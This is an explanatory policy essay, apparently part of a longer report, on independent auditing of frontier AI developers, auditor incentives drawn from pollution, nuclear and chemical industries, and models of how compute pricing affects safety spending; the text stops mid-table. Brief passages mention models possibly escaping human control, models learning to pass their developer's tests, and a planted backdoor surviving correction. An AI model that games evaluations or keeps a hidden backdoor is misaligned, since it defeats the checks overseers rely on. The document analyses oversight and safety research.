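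Federal rules were still being drafted in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic has also promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

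### What government institutes test

The two most active government testers are the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both grew out of the safety institutes that jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They study whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and whether attackers can get around its safeguards. The British institute also studies whether models might escape human control.

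Companies take part voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The institutes give the companies feedback, but neither is a regulator, and these agreements do not let them block a release.

They can get much more access than ordinary customers. In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without the usual refusals, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. American testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer during a session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

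Government testers can also use secret information about weapons that METR or Apollo Research could not lawfully hold. But these examples concern models and their safeguards, not how a company makes decisions or divides its compute. A developer could cooperate fully with both institutes and still cut its spending on safety without either one noticing.

### Leaks, cost and the shortage of auditors

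Every outsider who can see a model's weights or training methods is another possible source of a leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

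Auditors can reduce this danger by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, and by taking away only their conclusions. Software such as PySyft, which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out, can also help by running tests on confidential material in protected areas of a chip. Brundage and colleagues want these protected areas to stop the company from watching the tests and training its models to pass them.

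Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. For a company worth a trillion dollars, $1 million is a millionth of its value. The expense would be a much greater burden for a small developer, which is a reason to match the level of audit to the danger. Delay may matter more to a large company than the fee, because answering auditors' questions takes up the time of researchers it needs to compete.

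More funding can't quickly increase the number of qualified auditors. METR now works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Neither METR nor Transluce is taking payment for this work, but Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

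Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia, with one organisation leading and specialists in areas such as biology or computer security joining as needed. They also want one body to accredit auditors and another to inspect their work. This would help spread the work, but if governments required AAL-2 audits now, people who had never done one would have to carry out many of them.

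### Could an audit create false confidence?

An auditor can check whether a company ran a test, but it is much harder to check whether passing the test means that a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to talk of "auditing". Companies rarely make standard claims about safety that an outsider could prove or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may also have learned during training to do well on its developer's tests.

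Competent auditors can also reach different answers because they use different methods. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, points out that results depend partly on the software that connects a model to its tools. With better software, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. An audit that leaves out this software may underestimate what the company's agents can do.

Assurance levels help if people read them. A company could advertise a narrow claim, such as "We found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability in three weeks of tests", as "independently audited". METR gave a wide range for its Anthropic estimate and stated plainly that most of the best evidence was missing. Bot Mutiny put both the estimate and the redactions in its headline, so at least some readers saw the warning.

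Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that many researchers can debate it and develop better methods. Anthropic withheld evidence on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is serious in a race, but it is also convenient for the company, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material would have helped a rival. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, who could judge the redactions without making the secrets public.

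### No power to stop a release

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't make them leave. Gyges points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. If METR found that a model was too dangerous to release, it could warn the company and publish its conclusion, but Anthropic could release the model anyway.

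How much outside auditing matters depends on which game best describes the companies' incentives. In a Stag Hunt, a believable report that a rival is careful may be enough to keep both companies careful. The auditor then needs access and credibility, but no power over the companies.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, an audit deters a company from cutting corners only if the chance of detection times the penalty is more than the 1 that the company gains by doing so. Embedded evaluators can raise the chance of detection from one in twenty to one in two, but if the penalty is only 1, such as a week of bad press, the expected penalty is 0.5 and the company still gains by cutting corners. A larger penalty has to come from someone who acts on the auditor's report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments should require audits of the AI systems they buy, so that a developer without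 a satisfactory audit would lose a customer.

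## What keeps an auditor honest: evidence from other industries

An audit can deter carelessness only if the auditor is willing to report bad news. In most markets, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Auditors may therefore lose a client if they report serious problems, and may attract new clients if they are known to be lenient.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. Bond issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

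An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth if the expected penalty for a false report is greater than the value of the business they expect to lose by being honest. Better detection, heavier penalties or removing the client's power to dismiss the auditor would all help. Duflo and colleagues tested a combination of such changes in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat.

### The trial in Gujarat

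Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the original rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

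Plants hired and paid their own auditors, for about $480 per audit on average. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones.

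| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant hires one | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat fee of about $900 |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, about $1,050 an audit for the most accurate half of auditors, $800 for the next quarter and $700 for the rest |

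The colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old rules and found that the audits were often wrong. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, with most readings just below the limit. The colleges found that 59 percent of the plants were over it. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

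Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Better incentives therefore changed how the same firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

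Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty from the board. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the board threatened closure or cut off its utilities less than 10 percent of the time. When a plant exceeded ten times the limit, the board did so more than 70 percent of the time.

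The trial tested all the new rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the rules also depended on one another. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable. They also warn that rechecking might become less effective over time if the people doing it began to collude with auditors.

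Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor and the plant pays a fixed cost. The plant therefore funds its own audit but cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also use random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the national rules for letting a government official's findings override an auditor's and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits.

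### What could carry over to AI

A fixed fee would be easy to copy, but random assignment requires enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. In AI, METR already works inside two frontier developers, and few other organisations could replace it. A new team would also need months to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year. AI developers could accept an auditor picked at random from three or four qualified teams every few years. They might want to reject a team on security grounds, but an unlimited right to do so would let them go back to choosing their own auditor.

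Rechecks are also less effective when there are few companies to audit. Suppose each audit has an independent one-in-five chance of being rechecked. An auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked. An auditor who has only two clients and falsifies both audits has a 36 percent chance. Rechecking two audits in three would raise that to 89 percent. It would take less work to sample individual claims within every audit, for instance by repeating a fifth of the tests or comparing a fifth of the compute figures with the original records.

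Measurement is the hardest part to copy. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar results, but two teams that test a model for deception may not. If auditors earned a bonus for matching the recheck, they might choose conventional tests and leave out surprising findings. An accuracy bonus would work better for factual questions, such as whether a company tested a model before its staff began using it.

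The pollution board could also punish plants for violations the auditors found. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. No comparable authority backs AI evaluators in the United States, so more honest reports might change developers' behaviour less.

One advantage of a small market is that an auditor caught lying would struggle to hide from future clients. But Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably produced good reports without regulatory oversight.

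### Nuclear power and chemicals

Companies can also inspect one another through an industry body. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American chemical trade group, created the Responsible Care program in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

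| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | INPO and staff from other plants inspect and grade each plant | Each company assesses itself |
| Standards | Detailed standards for running a plant | Six codes with more than 100 practices, but each company sets its own targets |
| Pressure to improve | Grades affect insurance premiums; INPO can press a company's board to act | Embarrassment in front of other companies; the threat of expulsion, which the association had never carried out |
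| Regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant | No regulator enforces the codes |

INPO's reports are confidential, but it has twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. In one of these cases, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

American nuclear plants improved greatly after INPO began work. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and 91 percent by 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year per plant to none. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says that workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents fell to a seventh of their 1980s levels.

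These figures don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. There was no comparison group of American nuclear operators outside the scheme, the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Output is also an indirect measure of safety. Much of the evidence comes from the industry itself, and INPO wrote the section on the industry's safety work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

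The evidence on Responsible Care is stronger because many chemical companies never joined. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using emissions data from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. Members also cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The study found no sign that membership helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members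 continued at their old pace.

King and Lenox suggest that a dirty company could join and gain respectability without doing much, because outsiders couldn't easily tell which members had changed how they worked. The association also had limited power to punish members, partly because of antitrust law. However, the study did not measure accidents, and members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

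The scheme later changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the scheme achieve its promise. We therefore can't judge the revised scheme by the results from the 1990s. Lenox (2004) drew on later studies of the scheme in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* and still saw free riding and attracting poor performers as general problems for self-regulation. King concludes that effective schemes usually have clear, impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaign groups.

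Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation. World Nuclear News counted 26 American utilities with reactors at 66 sites in *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the AI industry. But AI developers compete much harder than nuclear utilities did, and an American AI developer, unlike a nuclear plant, doesn't need a licence to operate.

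The standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would start without government oversight. If its members also assessed themselves, it would resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO. It could avoid this by using outside inspectors and giving them a way to report serious failures to a government agency. It would also have to decide who sees the results. Keeping grades confidential, as INPO does, may encourage staff to be candid with inspectors, but it would prevent the grades from reassuring rival companies.

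### Who checks the auditors?

In financial auditing, the company under audit still chooses and pays its auditor. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB decides who may carry out these audits, investigates poor work and imposes fines. The Act also restricts the other services an auditor can sell to the companies it audits. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

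Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could examine every major audit instead of a sample. Its inspectors would need access to evidence that the public cannot see, including anything the developer had redacted.

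Creating this body would probably take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. Assessors without access to the confidential evidence could compare the published methods and terms, but would struggle to catch a dishonest auditor.

### Ways to pay and choose AI auditors

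Each of the main proposals deals with a different part of the conflict of interest:

| Proposal | How it helps | Main problem in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | A company can't pay more for a kinder report | Someone still has to choose the auditors |
| Random assignment | A company can't shop for a lenient auditor | Very few teams are qualified |
| Government payment | The auditor doesn't need the company's money | Funding may depend on politics |
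| Payment by insurers | The insurer loses money if an auditor misses a danger that it covers | Insurers have little reason to look for harms they don't cover |
| Cooling-off periods | An auditor can't move straight into a job at a company it has just audited | They shrink an already small pool of experts |
| Published terms | Outsiders can see who may veto, redact or delay a report | They reveal a conflict but don't remove it |

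METR and Transluce work unpaid, so they can't lose a fee by reporting bad news, but they can lose access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and could choose different ones next time. Accenture's work for Anthropic follows the usual model, in which the company chooses and pays the evaluator. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic reportedly prefers, would change who pays but not necessarily who chooses. Many of the terms of the embedded projects are public.

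Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Brundage himself used to work at OpenAI and is now at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. People who have worked at AI companies know where a developer might hide a problem, so a long ban on hiring them could make audits worse. Audits would lose less expertise if auditors had to wait a year before taking jobs at companies they had just audited, or if former employees were kept off audits of their old employer. Neither rule would deal with friendships between auditors and developers' staff.

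Gujarat's current system suggests a practical arrangement for AI, in which developers pay a fixed amount into a fund and an independent body chooses the auditors. If five developers each paid $2 million a year, the fund would have $10 million. At $1.5 million each, five AAL-2 audits would cost $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million for other teams to recheck them.

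## How the price of compute changes spending on safety

A government or cloud company could reward developers that pass a safety audit by selling them cheaper compute, which every frontier developer wants. But developers could also use that compute to race faster. Compute is getting cheaper anyway, as machine learning chips have been delivering about twice as much computation per dollar every two years.

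### How the model works

Jensen and colleagues modelled how developers respond to the price of compute. Several developers compete for a single prize, worth 1 to the winner. Each buys compute at a price of r per unit and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). This produces a level of performance, p, and a level of safety, s:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

| Symbol | What it measures |
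|---|---|
| A, B | How productive the developer is at safety (A) and at performance (B) |
| α, β | How fast safety (α) and performance (β) grow with compute; at 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result |
| θ | How much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable; at 1, doubling performance halves safety unless Xs rises too |

A high θ means a high safety tax. θ can also be zero or negative, for instance if customers judge a self-driving car to perform well only when it is safe. Experiments support the performance formula, since neural networks tend to improve as a power of the compute they use. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence for the safety formula.

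A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. If its performance is 3 and its only rival's is 1, it wins three times out of four. Its chance of causing no disaster is s/(1 + s), so s is the odds of avoiding one. A developer with s = 4 has four-to-one odds, or an 80 percent chance, of avoiding a disaster.

In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The probability that none of them does, σ, is the product of each developer's probability of not causing one. If that probability is 80 percent for each of two developers, σ is 64 percent. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

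Each developer chooses Xs and Xp to maximise its expected payoff:

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

Here σq is the chance that the developer wins the race and the race ends safely, d is what it loses in a disaster in addition to the prize, and r(Xs + Xp) is what it spends on compute. When one developer becomes safer, every developer benefits, but that developer alone pays for the safety, so they face a collective action problem.

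### When dearer compute makes AI safer

For identical developers, raising the price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, substitute the formula for p into the formula for s:

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both Xs and Xp by c, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so using more compute with the same split makes the system less safe.

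Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. A developer with s = 4 then gets four times as much compute and splits it as before:

| θ | Safety, s | Chance of causing no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises from 4 to 5.66 | Rises from 80% to 85% |
| 1 | Stays at 4 | Stays at 80% |
| 1.5 | Falls from 4 to 2.83 | Falls from 80% to 74% |

These figures illustrate returns to scale. They are not an equilibrium, because developers would change the split when the price changed.

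In equilibrium, the last unit of compute that a developer buys for either use must be worth exactly its price. For two identical developers, this gives:

r·Xs = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + s)

r·Xp = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)]

The price r appears only on the left, so at any given level of safety, each developer wants to spend a fixed amount of money on each use. Halving the price therefore doubles the compute it buys for each use. This is the same scaling as before, so the same condition determines whether safety rises or falls. Developers adjust their spending as safety changes, which makes the effect smaller.

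The size of this adjustment is easiest to see in an example. Keep α and β at 0.5, set d to 0, and start from a price at which both developers choose s = 4. Then cut the price to a quarter:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on safety | Falls from 33% to 28% | Rises from 50% to 57% |
| Each developer's chance of causing no disaster | Rises from 80% to 84% | Falls from 80% to 78% |
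| Chance that neither causes a disaster | Rises from 64% to 70% | Falls from 64% to 60% |

When θ is 1.5, both developers devote a larger share of their compute to safety but still become more dangerous. When θ is 0.5, they devote a smaller share and become safer. A rival or regulator that looked only at this share would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

Jensen and colleagues checked their general claims by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, and each claim held, but they did not prove the claims mathematically. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, treats the result as a restatement of the argument for slowing AI down. If safety needs a growing share of compute as systems improve, making compute more expensive probably helps. By the same reasoning, the steady fall in the price of compute would make AI more dangerous even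 if no policy changed.

### Does safety keep up with scale?

The model doesn't establish which side of the dividing line real AI is on, but it suggests measuring the exponent θβ/α. To keep s constant as performance compute grows, a developer has to increase Xs in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). If the exponent is above 1, safety takes a growing share of compute, and more expensive compute makes AI safer. If it is below 1, cheaper compute makes AI safer.

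In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated exponents of this kind for small open models. Some of the data came from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained models for tasks such as spotting spam and then trained them further to resist attacks. Canale calculated how much of this further training each model needed before attacks succeeded no more than 10 percent of the time. The required compute grew as model size to the power of 0.60, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78. As a share of the original training compute, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

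Canale also ran a pilot on the Qwen2.5 family of models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters:

| Problem to correct | Exponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Correction grew more slowly than model size |
| Risky dispositions that the model states when asked | 0.48 | Correction grew more slowly than model size |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | Unclear |
| A planted backdoor | None settled | Easy to remove when the trainers knew what triggered it; otherwise it survived at four of five model sizes |

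The clearest of these results favour cheap compute, but for false answers and risky dispositions, the exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models. A developer also has to deal with every serious risk, so the problem whose cost grows fastest will eventually account for most of the spending. Canale shows that fits to small models can miss this, because a fast-growing cost may still be a small part of the total. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and none of the tests measured s, the odds of a catastrophe.

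Cheaper compute also helps attackers, whom Jensen's model leaves out. Howe and colleagues found that when attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so it might disappear at larger sizes. While the advantage lasts, a price cut could make models easier to attack even if defending them took a falling share of each developer's budget.

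### Who should get the discount?

A seller of compute can also charge developers different prices, as cloud companies already do. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, if d, the loss a developer suffers in a disaster, is above zero. Once its rivals have almost no chance of winning, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its subsidised compute on safety. The rivals would still lose d in a disaster, so they have a reason not to cause one.

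A small subsidy can have the opposite effect and make the race slightly more dangerous. In the earlier example with θ = 1.5, suppose a subsidy halves the price of compute for only one of the two developers. Its chance of causing no disaster stays at about 80 percent, because its lead is too small for it to relax. Its rival has fallen behind and cuts safety to compete, so the rival's chance falls to 79 percent. The chance that neither causes a disaster drops from 64 to 63 percent.

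Jensen's summary points out that the result for large subsidies is little help to anyone who can't afford an enormous one. Such a subsidy would also give one company control of the most powerful AI, a danger the model does not include.

With a limited budget, it matters whether the subsidy goes to the leader or a laggard. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive at performance as the other, and offered a half-price subsidy. When θ was moderately high, subsidising only the leader was the safest policy. Both developers were reluctant to spend on safety. A bigger lead gave the leader some room to do so, while helping the laggard would have made the race closer. At still higher values of θ, it was best to subsidise neither.

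When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a subsidy to the leader may lead the laggard to neglect it. Subsidizing the laggard is then better than subsidizing the leader if either developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, the laggard's carelessness matters less, and subsidizing the leader is better whenever θ is above −1.

### Why helping the careful developer can backfire

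Giving a discount on compute to the developer that takes safety more seriously can increase the overall risk. Its rival may take more risks to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to compensate. If the careless developer gets the discount instead, its lead reduces the pressure on it to cut corners. The careful developer is then behind, but it is less willing than its rival would be to sacrifice safety to catch up.

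Jensen and colleagues tried two definitions of a careful developer. In one, the careful developer knows how hard safety is, while its rival underestimates it. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival is overconfident enough, subsidising the careful developer is always safer, because a developer that thinks safety is trivial won't use a subsidy to buy more safety. But if the rival is only moderately overconfident, subsidising the rival can be safer.

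In the other definition, the careful developer expects to lose more in a disaster, so it has a higher d. Jensen explored this in the post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*. With α and β at 0.5, and θ at either 0.5 or 1.5, it was safer to charge the careful developer more than its rival, even when the careful developer was also better at producing safety. Exceptions included some middling values of θ when the careful developer was also better at producing performance.

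Jensen suspects that this odd result depends on the assumption that any developer can cause a disaster and none can leave the race. If a rival that fell behind gave up, as it can in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a discount for the careful developer would look better. In practice, a government that charged companies more for worrying about disaster would also teach them to hide their worries. The model can't capture this effect because it fixes each developer's attitude in advance.

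### Paying for safety instead of compute

Jensen concluded that changing prices alone was not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts with conditions would probably work much better. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of a later paper with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three designs:

- a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research
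- a certified subsidy on all their spending, which they receive only if an auditor confirms that their plans will reach a set level of safety
- a penalty for developers that fail such an audit.

The safety-only subsidy, the certified subsidy and the penalty all generally do better than a subsidy that developers can spend as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can produce much more safety than the safety-only subsidy, and at lower cost.

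The example with θ = 1.5 shows how large the differences can be. The standard is s = 7, or an 87.5 percent chance of causing no disaster, and the auditor measures s perfectly. Costs are per developer, as a percentage of the prize, and exclude the auditor's fee.

| Policy | Chance that neither causes a disaster | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0 |
| Half price on all compute | 62% | 6.1% |
| Half price on compute for safety | 68% | 3.0% |
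| A quarter off all compute for developers that meet the standard | 77% | 2.3% |
| A penalty of 2% of the prize for developers that miss it | 77% | 0, since both meet it |

The safety-only subsidy also increases spending on performance. When safety becomes cheaper, a developer can buy more of it and still have more left to spend on performance than before. In this example, each developer increases its performance compute by about 24 percent, which cancels part of the gain in safety. Jensen found a similar effect in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, where making developers more productive at safety also led them to spend more on performance.

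The certified subsidy and the penalty both depend on how safe the developer ends up. Each increase in performance makes the standard harder to meet, so a developer that wants to race faster also has to spend more on safety. In the example, performance compute falls by about a fifth under the certified subsidy and by more than a third under the penalty. Because the certificate covers what the developer will do after receiving the money, the certified subsidy also avoids rewarding a company for a good record and having it then become careless. Any developer can qualify, so the subsidy does not simply leave careless developers behind, where they might take risks to catch up.

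The safety standard has to be proportionate to the discount on compute. If an auditor demanded near-certain safety in return for 5 percent off, developers would decline the discount and keep racing. A penalty does not have this problem, but it requires someone with the power to impose it.

### Why developers might accept a penalty

A company might be expected to resist any penalty, but the race may be a Prisoner's Dilemma. These are one developer's expected payoffs in the example without any policy, as a percentage of the prize:

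| | Rival meets the standard | Rival ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer meets the standard** | 31.2 | 24.5 |
| **Developer ignores it** | 32.5 | 25.6 |

Each developer gains a little by ignoring the standard, whatever its rival does. So both ignore it and end up with 25.6, when they could have had 31.2 by following it. A penalty of 2 percent of the prize removes that gain, and neither developer has to pay it because both then follow the standard. Both should therefore want the penalty, as long as it also applies to the other. They might even prefer a harsher one if a mild penalty would not stop a rival from cheating.

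The penalty would have to be larger if the auditor might miss a failure. Developers would also have to trust the auditor not to fail them by mistake. A leading developer that expects to win anyway may gain less from a common standard than the identical developers in this example.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which AI companies share compute and data through an intermediary that charges them a fee. A Pigouvian fee makes people pay for harm they cause to others. Sharing speeds up AI progress, and the total collected is supposed to equal the expected damage from the extra risk of catastrophe this creates. The intermediary could discourage companies from bypassing it by excluding those that do from profitable deals later. But it would have to put a price on the risk and start work before AI progress became too fast.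 Even if the fees matched the expected damage, the money would not undo a catastrophe.

### What happens when the assumptions change

**Safety is hard to measure.** Developers in the model generally know how safe their systems are, and an auditor is supposed to know too. But no existing test can show that a frontier developer has an 87.5 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If the auditor in the example overestimated s by a factor of two, both developers would already appear to have s = 8 and would pass without changing anything. The certified subsidy would then be an ordinary discount, and the chance that neither caused a disaster would fall from 64 to 63 percent. A subsidy would also worsen the auditor's conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their certifiers, as LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes they typically do.

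Safety also depends on what developers know about their rivals. Jensen's model assumes that developers know one another's abilities and beliefs, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning a rival's capability can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

Developers need researchers and data as well as compute. Jensen and colleagues focused on compute partly because a company can buy more chips faster than it can find more experts. But if safety work relies more on people than performance work does, more expensive compute would mainly hold back performance. A price rise could then improve safety even when θ is below α/β. The opposite could happen if safety work depended heavily on running large experiments.

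The model fixes the number of competitors, but expensive compute could drive small developers out, and cheap compute could bring new ones in. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms makes the race faster and riskier. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms.

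When the number of competing firms is below a critical level, they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are only a few firms. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Jensen's condition compares θ with α/β and doesn't depend on the number of firms, so a government that relied on either model alone could set the wrong price for compute.

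A compute supplier could also offer chips to a laggard in exchange for leaving the race, much as the leader offers discoveries in Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*. But the laggard could use the chips to start racing again.

**Companies may value speed for other reasons than beating rivals.** In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers compete once for a fixed prize. If a company also wants powerful AI sooner, for the revenue or for its own sake, it will keep spending on performance even when no rival can catch it. They acknowledge that their result for very large subsidies would then no longer be strictly true.

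Gan uses illustrative numbers to model a race in which arriving earlier is valuable. Three companies each use 5 percent of their compute for safety and 50 percent for research into more capable models, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three have to raise their safety share to 25 percent, they also raise their research share to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers, and the risk falls to 53.6 percent. If a common rule also set the research share at the level best for the companies jointly, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

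Making safety research more productive has a similar drawback. In Gan's example, a 25 percent improvement would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their old research share. Instead they speed up, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Faster racing could therefore cancel much of the benefit of a subsidy that only required companies to spend a quarter of their compute on safety. The benefit of a certificate that depended on the safety they achieved would be harder to offset in this way, provided the auditor counted the danger from moving faster.

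## Compute rewards in practice

Real schemes attach much weaker conditions to compute than the certified subsidy does. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer receiving cheaper or earlier compute for passing a safety audit. Most existing schemes are either developers' promises about their own chips or gifts of computing time to outside researchers.

| Scheme | Who provides the compute | Condition | Who checks | Outcome so far |
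|---|---|---|---|---|
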